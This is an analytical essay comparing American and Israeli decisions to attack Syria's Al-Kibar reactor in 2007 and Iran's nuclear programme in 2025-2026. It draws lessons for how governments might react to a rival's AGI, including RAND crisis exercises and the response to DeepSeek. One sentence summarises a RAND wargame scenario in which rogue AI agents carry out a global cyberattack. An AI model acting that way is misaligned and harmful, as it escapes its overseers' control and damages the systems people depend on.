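The weapons specialist Jeffrey Lewis asks in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) why the missing plants reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where they were. His objection is strong because Syria would not need a reprocessing plant until the reactor had produced some used fuel, and American agencies had failed to identify the reactor itself during about six years of construction. Suppose an official thought there was a 95 percent chance that the reactor was for weapons, and that the agencies had a 20 percent chance of finding a reprocessing plant if Syria was building weapons. Their failure to find one should lower the official's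 estimate only to about 94 percent.

In 2007 the agencies attached low confidence to a judgement that hardly any of them doubted. They had made nearly the opposite mistake in the 2002 Estimate on Iraq, when they expressed high confidence in chemical and biological weapons that did not exist.

Analysts could infer much more about the purpose of a reactor from its design and its lack of power lines than they could about the purpose of an AI data centre from its design.

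### Why Bush declined to attack

Bush's advisers considered three ways to stop the reactor, including a commando raid and a stealth bomber strike. Commandos could destroy it quietly, but they might not be able to carry enough explosives, and Syria might catch them. Stealth bombers could certainly destroy it, but CIA analysts expected President Bashar al-Assad to respond with war. Hayden thought Assad could not bear another humiliation after international pressure had forced him to withdraw from Lebanon in 2005.

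Hayden recalls that intelligence officials preferred an ultimatum. The United States would publish the photographs, give Assad days or weeks to dismantle the reactor under inspection, and attack if he refused. The delay would also give Assad time to take some of the 7,000 Americans in Syria hostage. Several officials who drafted the options doubted that diplomacy would work, because Assad could stall until the reactor was running.

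At a meeting in the White House residence on 17 June, Cheney argued for an American air strike. When Bush asked whether anyone agreed with him, nobody raised a hand, according to Cheney's memoir *In My Time*, as quoted in the newspaper Dawn.

Cheney was more concerned with American credibility than with the one-percent doctrine, which his case did not need because nearly everyone in the room already thought a weapons programme likely. After North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, Bush had warned that he would hold the country fully accountable if it passed nuclear material to other states, and Cheney wanted to show that the warning was serious. He also hoped to frighten Assad out of his alliance with Iran, according to *Duty*, the memoir of defence secretary Robert Gates, as quoted in Consortium News' *Israel's Ploy Selling a Syrian Nuke Strike*.

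Gates thought an open American attack would cause a "firestorm" at home and abroad. *Robert Gates on How Israel & Saudi Arabia Pressure US into Wars* quotes his prediction that people would see it as the act of a "trigger-happy administration" and that it could endanger American efforts in Iraq and Afghanistan. Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, feared a war with both Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that had fought Israel to a stalemate in 2006. She was also trying to protect nuclear talks with North Korea and a planned Middle East peace conference.

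Hayden says that Bush ended the discussion by concluding that the reactor was "not imminent danger" and that the United States would therefore not attack. The New York Sun's *CIA Chief Says Syria Reactor Could Make Two Bombs* reports Hayden's later estimate that the reactor would have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of starting. Syria would still have had to separate the plutonium and build a weapon, so Bush was right that no bomb was close. But he was now requiring the kind of imminent threat that justifies preemption, although in 2002 he had said that the country could not wait for final proof about Iraq.

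### How Iraq raised the standard of proof

Bush told Olmert that he could not "justify an attack on a sovereign nation" unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* quotes the remark from his memoir *Decision Points*.

The intelligence failure in Iraq could have raised the standard of proof by making leaders trust intelligence less or by making other people trust the leaders less. Cheney's memoir supports the first explanation, since he thought his colleagues were still wary because of the bad intelligence about Iraq. Bush's order to be certain also suggests he did not want to repeat the mistake.

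By June, however, the checks had removed most of the private doubt. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen, Edelman and Hannah, 2011) says the president's advisers had few doubts about the reactor's purpose. All four writers took part in the deliberations and wrote in defence of Cheney, and Hannah was Cheney's national security adviser. Hayden and Bush, who opposed a strike, also say they believed the reactor was for weapons. But Bush would have had to defend an attack in public with a CIA assessment marked "low confidence" and photographs from Israel. In Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, an analyst blames the administration's earlier exaggeration of intelligence on Iraq for limiting what Bush could do about Syria.

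Abrams and colleagues object that such a standard is dangerous because conclusive evidence usually arrives too late. Cheney had asked for years about reports of North Korean nuclear officials visiting Syria, and analysts had replied that they had low confidence in any nuclear cooperation until they saw photographs of a nearly complete reactor. This is a good argument against treating low confidence as reassurance, but a weaker one for bombing, since a government that attacked on every such report would sometimes hit a harmless building.

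### The Begin doctrine and Osirak

Israeli leaders applied a different standard. Under the Begin doctrine, Israel will not let an enemy in the Middle East acquire nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Menachem Begin established it in June 1981, when he sent aircraft to destroy Osirak, an Iraqi reactor. Iraq had no bomb at the time, so the strike set a precedent for attacking the means of making one.

By that standard, the missing reprocessing plant mattered much less. The Mossad judged that a reactor of this type had no purpose except to make a bomb. When Bush told Olmert that the CIA could not find a weapons team, Olmert replied that the team might be hidden inside Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center, according to an excerpt from Yaakov Katz's *Shadow Strike* in The Jerusalem Post.

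Osirak also gave the Israelis some idea of what penalties an attack might bring. Abrams (2025) recalls in *America's Long Road from Osirak to Fordow* that Begin gave Washington no warning. The Reagan administration responded by withholding four F-16s and supporting a United Nations resolution against Israel, as Doran describes in *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of Katz's book. Israel could easily bear such penalties, and Begin called the raid a precedent for every future Israeli government. Some Americans later agreed with him. After the 1991 Gulf War, Cheney, who had been defence secretary, sent the Israeli commander of the raid a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor with a note of thanks.

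But the raid did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, as American agencies discovered after the Gulf War. Israel could therefore expect an attack on al-Kibar to delay Syria's nuclear program, but not to guarantee that Syria would never try again.

In 2007 the doctrine mostly helped Olmert by giving his colleagues a shared starting point. Nearly all of them agreed that Israel had to stop the reactor, and they argued about when and how. Olmert's own decision did not follow automatically from the doctrine. He later opposed a unilateral Israeli attack on Iran and said that each case needed separate examination.

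### The approaching start-up

The reactor at Al-Kibar stood about 900 yards from the Euphrates. Once Syria fueled and started it, bombing it could release radioactive material into the river, which flows into Iraq. Israeli officials therefore treated the start-up as the deadline for an attack. In early August Syria finished the pipes and pump house that would cool the reactor. American analysts could see no work left to do and judged that the reactor could start at any time, although several weeks or months of testing would more likely come first.

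Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June, disputed this deadline. He told the security cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river, and he wanted more time to prepare the army in the north for Syrian retaliation. Olmert suspected a political motive, because an official inquiry into his conduct of the 2006 war was due to report around the end of the year and might force him from office, leaving Barak to lead the attack. Barak said that Olmert was set on attacking and took little interest in the details. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts of the timing, but Barak's claim needed stronger evidence because contamination could not be undone if he was wrong.

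Diplomacy could have ended Israel's chance to strike even sooner. On 13 July Bush telephoned Olmert and proposed to expose the reactor and demand that Assad dismantle it. Accounts differ on whether he meant to begin with an envoy to Damascus or with the United Nations. Olmert called the plan "very disturbing". If Assad learned that Israel knew about the reactor, he could surround it with air defences or, as Elliott Abrams put it to Makovsky, put a kindergarten nearby. The Americans thought their stealth aircraft could handle Syria's defences, so they could probably still have bombed a reinforced site. Israel depended more on surprise, so it risked being unable to strike if it let the Americans try diplomacy first.

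### A quiet attack

According to Katz, Olmert told Bush that Israel would destroy the reactor itself, and Bush answered that the United States would not get in the way. American officials later insisted that Israel had neither asked for a "green light" nor received one. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Olmert took the lack of an American objection as permission. Gates was furious, and Abrams recalls in the Washington Examiner's *Bob Gates and Israel* that Gates wanted to put American military aid and political support at risk to make Israel back down, but Bush refused.

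Dagan disagreed with the CIA about how Assad would react to an Israeli strike. He argued that Assad preferred to avoid direct confrontation, and that retaliating would reveal a reactor he had hidden even from his ally Russia. If Israel attacked secretly and never boasted about it, Assad could pretend nothing had happened. Israeli officials called this a "zone of denial".

The two forecasts were partly about different attacks. CIA analysts were considering a strike by American bombers that the president would have to explain to Congress and the world, publicly humiliating Assad. Dagan was describing a small Israeli raid followed by silence. Israel could therefore expect to face milder consequences for destroying the same building.

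The security cabinet voted for the attack on 5 September, with one minister abstaining, and eight aircraft took off that night. They dropped 17 tons of explosives and killed at least ten workers. Syria put its mobile missiles on high alert but did not fire them. Assad said that Israel had hit an unused military building. Hayden later admitted that Dagan had been right and his own analysts wrong.

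One good outcome does not prove that the risk was small. Olmert and Barak had added a warning of possible war to the cabinet's resolution, and they followed the raid from an underground command centre that would have served as Olmert's bunker if Syria had fought back.

### What inspectors found

Syria demolished the remains of the reactor in October 2007 and covered the site with earth. It admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for one day in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli bombs, and later reported traces of graphite, the material that surrounds the fuel in a reactor like Yongbyon's. The IAEA eventually concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June 2011 it found that Syria had broken its obligations by not declaring the reactor.

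These findings support the American and Israeli judgement that the building was a reactor, but they are much weaker evidence of its purpose. When Makovsky wrote in 2012, nobody had found a reprocessing plant, and Syria had refused to let inspectors visit three other suspected sites. Syria's secrecy and its hurry to clear the ruins are hard to reconcile with a peaceful project. Robert Kelley of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that analysts ignored or misread important signs in the satellite images. He also writes that American agencies had only low confidence that the building was a reactor, but their low confidence was about its purpose.

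### Which differences mattered most

| | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Threat from a Syrian bomb | Serious, but mainly to its allies, troops and credibility | "Existential", in the government's view |
| Proof leaders wanted | Agencies willing to call it a weapons programme | An enemy's reactor suited to making bombs |
| Expected Syrian response | War | Silence, if the attack stayed secret |
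| Time available | Enough to try an ultimatum | Until start-up, or until Assad learned that Israel knew |
| If it did not attack | Israel probably would | Probably nobody would |

The biggest reason the two governments chose differently is that a Syrian bomb threatened Israel more than the United States. Suppose both governments saw a 95 percent chance that the reactor was for weapons and were certain that an attack would destroy it. If a Syrian bomb would mean a loss of 100 for Israel and an attack would mean a loss of 20, attacking would prevent an average loss of 95 and be well worth it. If the same bomb would mean a loss of only 15 for the United States, an attack that meant a loss of 20 would not be worthwhile even with complete proof. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two governments can agree on the evidence and still choose differently.

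It is less certain that Bush would have refused if the CIA had found a reprocessing plant. His remark to Olmert implies that he might have attacked, and more proof would have strengthened Cheney's position. But the United States would still have been fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the CIA would have feared Syrian retaliation just as much. Those objections would probably still have turned most of his advisers against a strike. The demand for proof helped Bush explain his choice and may have tipped it, but I doubt it was the main cause.

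The deadline explains the timing of Israel's attack better than the reason for it. American officials also wanted to stop the reactor before it ran, and summed up their policy as "no core, no war", meaning no working reactor and no regional conflict. They could try a slower method partly because they expected Israel to attack. Hayden says he was "pretty comfortable" that Israel would strike if the United States did not. Bush therefore never had to choose between attacking and letting Syria start the reactor, which makes the American decision weaker evidence of restraint than it looks.

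A government worried about a rival's AGI might also leave an attack to a more exposed ally. The ultimatum that Bush preferred would be harder to use. Assad could not have moved his reactor after a warning, but an AI company could copy its models to another data centre within hours or days.

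## Iran, 2025 to 2026: attacks on a programme of disputed intent

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a larger war that had not been settled by early December. Unlike Syria, which had hidden its reactor, Iran had declared its main nuclear plants, and inspectors visited them regularly. Foreign governments therefore knew a good deal about what Iran had but disagreed about what its leaders meant to do with it.

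### What inspectors had measured

Fuel for most power reactors contains no more than about 5 percent uranium-235, the type of uranium a bomb needs, while bomb fuel usually contains about 90 percent. Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60 percent, by which point most of the work of reaching 90 percent is done. According to the IAEA's report of 31 May, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had 408.6 kilograms of this material in mid-May, 133.8 kilograms more than in early February. The agency estimates that about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for nine and had added about three bombs' worth in 14 weeks. Production had sped up in December 2024, when Iran began supplying centrifuges at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, with uranium enriched to a higher level than before.

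The uranium enriched to 60 percent was the best-measured part of the programme. Inspectors checked all of it once Iran had removed it from the centrifuges, and they relied on Iranian estimates for only a small part of the total uranium stock. They knew much less about the centrifuges themselves. Iran had stopped letting them monitor its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the IAEA did not expect ever to reconstruct what Iran had built since. Inspectors could count the roughly 20,000 centrifuges installed in declared plants but could not rule out others elsewhere.

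### What governments inferred

The uranium showed how quickly Iran could make bomb fuel, but not whether its leaders had decided to. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that US intelligence agencies still judged Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon". She said the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) also quotes her warning that Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly. The agencies' written assessment, quoted by Iran Times, added that pressure on Khamenei to restart the programme had "probably built".

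A second IAEA report of 31 May concluded that three sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, highlighted the IAEA report's new details about four suspect sites and missing nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasised the finding that there were "no credible indications" of such a programme still under way, and argued that there was time to negotiate. Both readings were fair, because Iran had deceived inspectors for years and the inspectors had no good evidence that it was building a bomb in 2025.

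In a statement on the day of the attack, published by Israel Hayom (2025), Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs, which matched the inspectors' figures. He also said that Iran had taken unprecedented steps in recent months to turn this uranium into weapons, and could have one within a year or even "a few months". Israel did not publish its evidence for these steps. The Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had shown it to American officials, who thought Iran was still doing research and had not decided to build a bomb.

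CNN reported that American agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to make a nuclear weapon and deliver it to a target. This estimate conflicts with Netanyahu's forecast less than it appears to, because a crude device takes much less time to build than a warhead that fits on a missile. Both forecasts also depended on when Iran decided to start.

### Why Israel attacked when it did

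Israel began planning the attack well before the IAEA's reports of May 2025. Netanyahu said on 13 June that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first set the attack for the end of April. In the autumn of 2024 Israel had killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, destroyed much of the movement's missile arsenal, and bombed Iran's best air defences. In December Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria, which gave Israeli aircraft a safer route to Iran.

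These events made an attack look less damaging to Israel but revealed nothing new about what Khamenei wanted. Suppose Israeli leaders saw a 20 percent chance that Iran would build a bomb, which would mean a loss of 100, and thought an attack had a 60 percent chance of preventing it. The attack would then prevent an average loss of 12. That would justify attacking if the attack itself led to losses of 10, but not if it led to losses of 20.

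Iran had possessed enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for one bomb since 2022, and Israel had not attacked. This supports the view that opportunity explains the timing of the attack better than doubt about Iran's intent does. A Washington Post report also supports this view. It said that Israeli leaders had decided in March 2025 to strike by June at the latest, partly because they expected Iran to rebuild its air defences later in the year. If the report is right, Israel's opportunity was shrinking because its military advantage was temporary, and it would have shrunk even if Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

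However, the danger was also growing. Iran's stock was rising fast, and a country that has lost its allies and its air defences has a stronger reason to want a bomb. Netanyahu gave this as his reason for the order of November 2024. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether Israel acted because of the opportunity or the danger. Doubt about Iran's intent probably mattered most as a standing condition, since Israel would have had little reason to use the opportunity if it had been sure that Iran would never build a bomb. Israeli leaders had also learned from the Begin doctrine not to wait for proof that a rival had decided to build one.

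Israel attacked while the United States and Iran were still negotiating. President Trump had threatened Iran with war soon after Gabbard's testimony, Fox News reported, and talks had begun in April. Trump had set a 60-day deadline, and the attack came on the 61st day. The negotiators were due to meet again in Oman on 15 June.

When the IAEA's reports came out, Israel called on other countries to "act now to stop Iran", according to Euronews (2025). On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The board did not find that Iran was making a weapon. The same day, Iran told the agency it would set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled because the attack had begun.

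### How Trump treated his agencies' judgement

On 17 June, when a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said", and added that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. Three days later he said his intelligence agencies were wrong. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish one. This statement was about Iran's capability, so it did not contradict her March testimony about what Iran had decided.

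After the American attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further, telling CBS that it was "irrelevant" whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon because Iran already had everything it needed to build one. In 2007 President Bush would not attack Syria's reactor unless his agencies would call it part of a weapons programme, but under Rubio's standard, having the means to build a weapon was enough. That standard resembles the one-percent doctrine because it treats a decision that Iran might never make as already made. Trump's remarks fit the doctrine less well, since he said that he believed the danger was near, not that a small chance of it justified an attack.

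The United States also faced a different choice on 22 June from the one Israel had faced nine days earlier, because Israel's attack had made an American one less dangerous and reduced the benefit of waiting. Israeli aircraft had removed much of what remained of Iran's air defences, but Israel had no bomb heavy enough to destroy Fordow. Inspectors had stopped work. The September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that on 13 June Iran's foreign minister told the agency that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Waiting would have brought the United States less evidence than before and given Iran more time to move its uranium.

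The United States suffered little immediate harm. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar on 23 June, after giving warning, and killed nobody. A ceasefire began the next day. Israel suffered more, with Iranian missiles killing about 30 people there. Israeli attacks killed roughly a thousand people in Iran.

### How much the attacks destroyed

Trump immediately said that the American strikes had completely destroyed all three targets, according to Jewish Insider (2025). Official estimates of the damage varied widely that summer.

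| Who made the estimate | Damage or delay |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked first assessment | A few months' delay, with low confidence |
| Director of the CIA | Key plants destroyed, which Iran would need years to rebuild |
| Pentagon spokesman | One to two years' delay |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years' delay |
| IAEA | Very significant damage expected at Fordow and extensive damage at Natanz, with no estimate of delay |

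Some of these estimates measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild an industry with 20,000 centrifuges, but it could enrich its 60 percent uranium further with a small fraction of that number. The time to a first bomb therefore depended on whether that uranium had survived and whether Iran had hidden any centrifuges. Both remained uncertain after the bombing. The IAEA was judging the damage from commercial satellite images, which show craters and collapsed entrances but not the underground halls.

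Later evidence about the known plants supports the longer estimates. On 28 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency could not rule out work at sites it did not know about.

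### How an attack can leave the attacker knowing less

Inspectors had visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and a plant at Natanz on 11 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium when the attack began, and had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. The agency aims to detect within a month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. But by early September it could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, and nobody outside Iran could establish how much lay under rubble and how much Iran had moved.

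The attack also gave Iran a reason to withhold a full account of its surviving uranium, which would tell Israel and the United States what to bomb next. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July. AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) quotes a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying in November 2026 that the agency's request to inspect damaged sites was probably meant to assess "the effectiveness of American weaponry". As with Iraq, the refusal to allow inspections was poor evidence of a weapons programme.

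A hypothetical example shows how the loss of evidence after an attack can outweigh the damage to the programme. Suppose Iran had a 10 percent chance of trying to build a bomb in a given year, and inspectors would miss 5 percent of attempts. The chance of a surprise bomb would be 0.5 percent. After an attack, the inspectors are gone, and other governments miss half of all attempts, but the damage means that only one attempt in five can succeed. The chance of a surprise bomb is now 1 percent. If the attack also doubles the chance that Iran tries, by persuading its leaders that they need a bomb, the figure rises to 2 percent. This example assumes that other governments could stop every attempt they detected. If they often failed to, the attack might still reduce the overall chance of an Iranian bomb.

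The attacks created the dispute over access, but later choices by Iran and its critics also kept inspectors out. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). But European governments had meanwhile restored UN sanctions, and on 20 November the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the attacks for the whole situation.

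A raid on an AI laboratory could have the same effect. Satellites can photograph trucks carrying uranium but not the copying of a model, and the company would have a strong reason to stop publishing test results.

### Did lost knowledge help bring on the war of 2026?

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that satellite images in early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The agency had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm "the nature and the purpose" of it, according to Newsday. The traffic at Isfahan might have meant that Iran was recovering its uranium for a weapon, moving it to protect it, or clearing rubble, and an inspector could have narrowed down these possibilities in a day.

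The United States spent January and February assembling its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February without reaching an agreement. Two days after the second meeting, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials and hit some of the nuclear sites again.

The attackers' stated reasons changed over time. They included Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its killing of thousands of protesters that winter, and Trump also spoke of changing the regime. Both governments presented the war as preemptive. Netanyahu later said, in remarks carried by United with Israel, that Israel had "precise intelligence" that Khamenei had ordered the nuclear and missile industries rebuilt under a mountain, too deep for even American bombers to reach.

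American intelligence agencies had reached a different conclusion. In written testimony for a Senate hearing on 18 March, Gabbard said that the 2025 attacks had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it, according to Zeale. She left this out of her spoken remarks and told a senator that she had been short of time, Asianet Newsable reported. When asked whether Iran had posed an imminent threat, she deferred to the president. Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'* also reports the CIA director's view that Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions. His statement was compatible with hers, because a country can keep an ambition without acting on it.

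The loss of knowledge about Iran's programme made it easier to argue for war. Without inspectors, people outside the intelligence services could not easily check Netanyahu's claim about work deep underground. Suspicion could also grow even if nothing was happening, as it had over Iraq after inspectors left in 1998. But uncertainty about uranium does not explain why the first strikes killed Iran's leader, since killing him would do little to locate a missing stockpile.

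Opportunity again explains more. Iran's air defences were in ruins, its currency had collapsed, and it had just seen huge protests. Its mild reply to the American attack of June 2025 may also have suggested that a second attack would meet little retaliation. Instead, Iran fired on American bases and on its Arab neighbours, hitting data centres in the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Iranian leaders had been able to treat the 2025 raid as limited, but they had no reason to show the same restraint after an attack that began by killing their head of state. By November the Pentagon estimated that the war had cost it $48.3 billion.

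### The conflict in December 2026

A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran International's *Iran intentions not enough without strong inspections, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Grossi said the memorandum gave his inspectors access, while Iranian officials suggested that important sites would stay closed until a final deal. This disagreement soon mattered little in practice. The two countries clashed over shipping in July, and Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to continue talking (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). Another truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) notes that neither of the year's two main diplomatic efforts had produced a lasting agreement.

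By early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers, Iran was still restricting traffic through the strait, and Qatari mediators were trying to revive the talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026) reports that on 1 December Trump said he no longer considered a deal necessary. Rubio had said in November that economic pressure made further military action unnecessary.

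The IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had kept its uranium in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency did not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material. In November the American military offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

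### The case for attacking

A leader's intentions can change quickly, and foreign intelligence may not find out in time. If Iran's leaders had decided to make bomb fuel, other governments would have had only weeks to react before Iran had it. Iran was the only member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60 percent. Its government replied that the treaty does not prohibit this and that inspectors were watching, but a country with one working nuclear power station had little civilian use for the material. Iran had also run a secret programme before, and nobody had monitored its centrifuge production for four years. Even if it had announced one more enrichment plant, Israel could reasonably fear that it was hiding another.

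Israel also had grounds to think that a late attack would fail. A bomb needs only a small part of Iran's stock, and trucks could take that much to a hidden plant once Iran had restored its air defences. Netanyahu said on 24 June 2025 that Israel would "soon have faced the danger of annihilation" if it had not acted (*Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, 2025). For a small country, even a modest probability of such a loss could justify a war of 12 days. The attack also appears to have delayed Iran's programme. A year later Netanyahu put the delay at "years", according to Newswav's *Netanyahu says Iran's path to nuclear bomb delayed by 'years'*, and Grossi's report that Iran had repaired nothing gives that claim some support.

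The argument for the second attack is that Israel and the United States could not let Iran rebuild its programme under a mountain, where no bomb could reach it. That argument depends on whether Israel's intelligence was right.

### The case for waiting

In June 2025 inspectors were still visiting the plants where Iran made its most highly enriched uranium. If Iran had started enriching it to 90 percent there, or had moved it elsewhere, they would probably have noticed within weeks. The United States could then have attacked with the same bombers and far more support from other countries. In the earlier example, an attack with a loss of 10 was better than doing nothing, but waiting for proof would have been better still, even if a later attack meant a loss of 20, as long as that attack had more than a 30 percent chance of success.

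Diplomacy had also worked before. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent and accepted closer inspection. Trump withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to abandon the limits a year later. A new agreement might have removed the uranium enriched to 60 percent from the country, which bombing could not do. The attack instead left inspectors unable to monitor that uranium and gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent.

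On the public evidence, waiting was the better choice for the United States before Israel attacked, because a short delay carried little risk for it and offered a good chance of learning more. Israel's decision is harder to judge, since Israel faced a greater danger and had fewer means of destroying a hardened site later. The second war has the weakest justification, because American agencies saw no rebuilding, the talks had not collapsed, and the missing uranium was a reason to get inspectors back into Iran, which the war made harder.

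## How officials have responded to a rival's AI

Foreign governments knew far more about Iran's uranium in 2025 than they know about a rival's most advanced AI. As far as the public knows, no leader has had to respond to a credible report that another country was about to reach AGI. So the evidence about what officials would do comes from exercises in which people rehearse the decision and from what governments have done about weaker AI systems.

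### Rehearsing a crisis

Participants in RAND's Infinite Potential exercises play senior American officials who are responding to alarming news about AI. RAND models each exercise on a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Girven, a member of the team, writes that policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, about 13 people took part in each.

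*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. The scenario opens with American intelligence indicating that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants then learn that a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and wants direct government help. They have to decide how much to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim.

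A simulated national security adviser led the discussion of options prepared by staff. Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American laboratories, and some suggested giving companies sensitive or even classified data. They also debated whether to hold back China's AI or seek an understanding with Beijing that would reduce the United States' lead.

Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about losing to China than about dangers to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American work. Those who put safety first were more willing to trade away part of the lead. How much time participants thought they had also depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

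An aggressive response in this exercise could be a crash programme to help American companies rather than an attack, but that could also alarm China and make a crisis harder to control. Still, the result supports Clark's view that much depends on what leaders believe about AGI. It also suggests that acting quickly on that belief can be dangerous. Before the Iraq war, technical experts' doubts about the intelligence often failed to reach top leaders, and officials who skip the normal process give dissenters even fewer chances to speak.

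Doubt also made participants want more evidence. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, as someone who sees value in waiting would. But this doesn't show whether participants' beliefs about AGI led to their policy views or the other way around. A participant who already favoured confronting China may have found the first-mover argument convincing for that reason.

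Other scenarios in the series raise different doubts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants' responses depended on whom they held responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about AI-designed viruses, with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists taking part. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of scenarios in spring 2025, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

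Exercises like these can show which questions officials disagree on and what information they would lack. They are much less useful for estimating how often real leaders would attack. Even if one in five such exercises would end in a recommendation to use force, there would be a 26 percent chance that none of six runs did. People who accept an invitation to an AGI exercise may also take AGI more seriously than the average minister does.

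The exercise format probably affects the choices as well. A two-hour meeting that has to end with a recommendation leaves little time to gather more information, which is the most obvious response to doubt. By contrast, American officials spent almost two years in 1963 and 1964 deliberating over China's bomb, and their interest in force declined over that time. Participants in an exercise also won't have to explain a war to voters. Girven describes the purpose as preparedness, not prediction.

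### The American response to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a surprisingly capable model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best American models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but added that cheaper AI could be a good thing.

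The $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres and Trump's executive order on American AI leadership were already under way when DeepSeek released R1, though they looked like responses to it. Both came out that week, too soon for R1 to have caused them. The measures below came later or concerned DeepSeek directly.

| 2025 | American measure | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| January | The Navy tells its personnel not to use DeepSeek | Hedging |
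| April | The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Denial of technology |
| May | The Commerce Department drops a Biden-era rule limiting chip sales worldwide | Less denial |
| July | The AI Action Plan calls for faster construction of data centres and for tests of Chinese models | Racing and hedging |
| July | The government agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again | Less denial |
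| September | A government testing centre reports that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones | Hedging |

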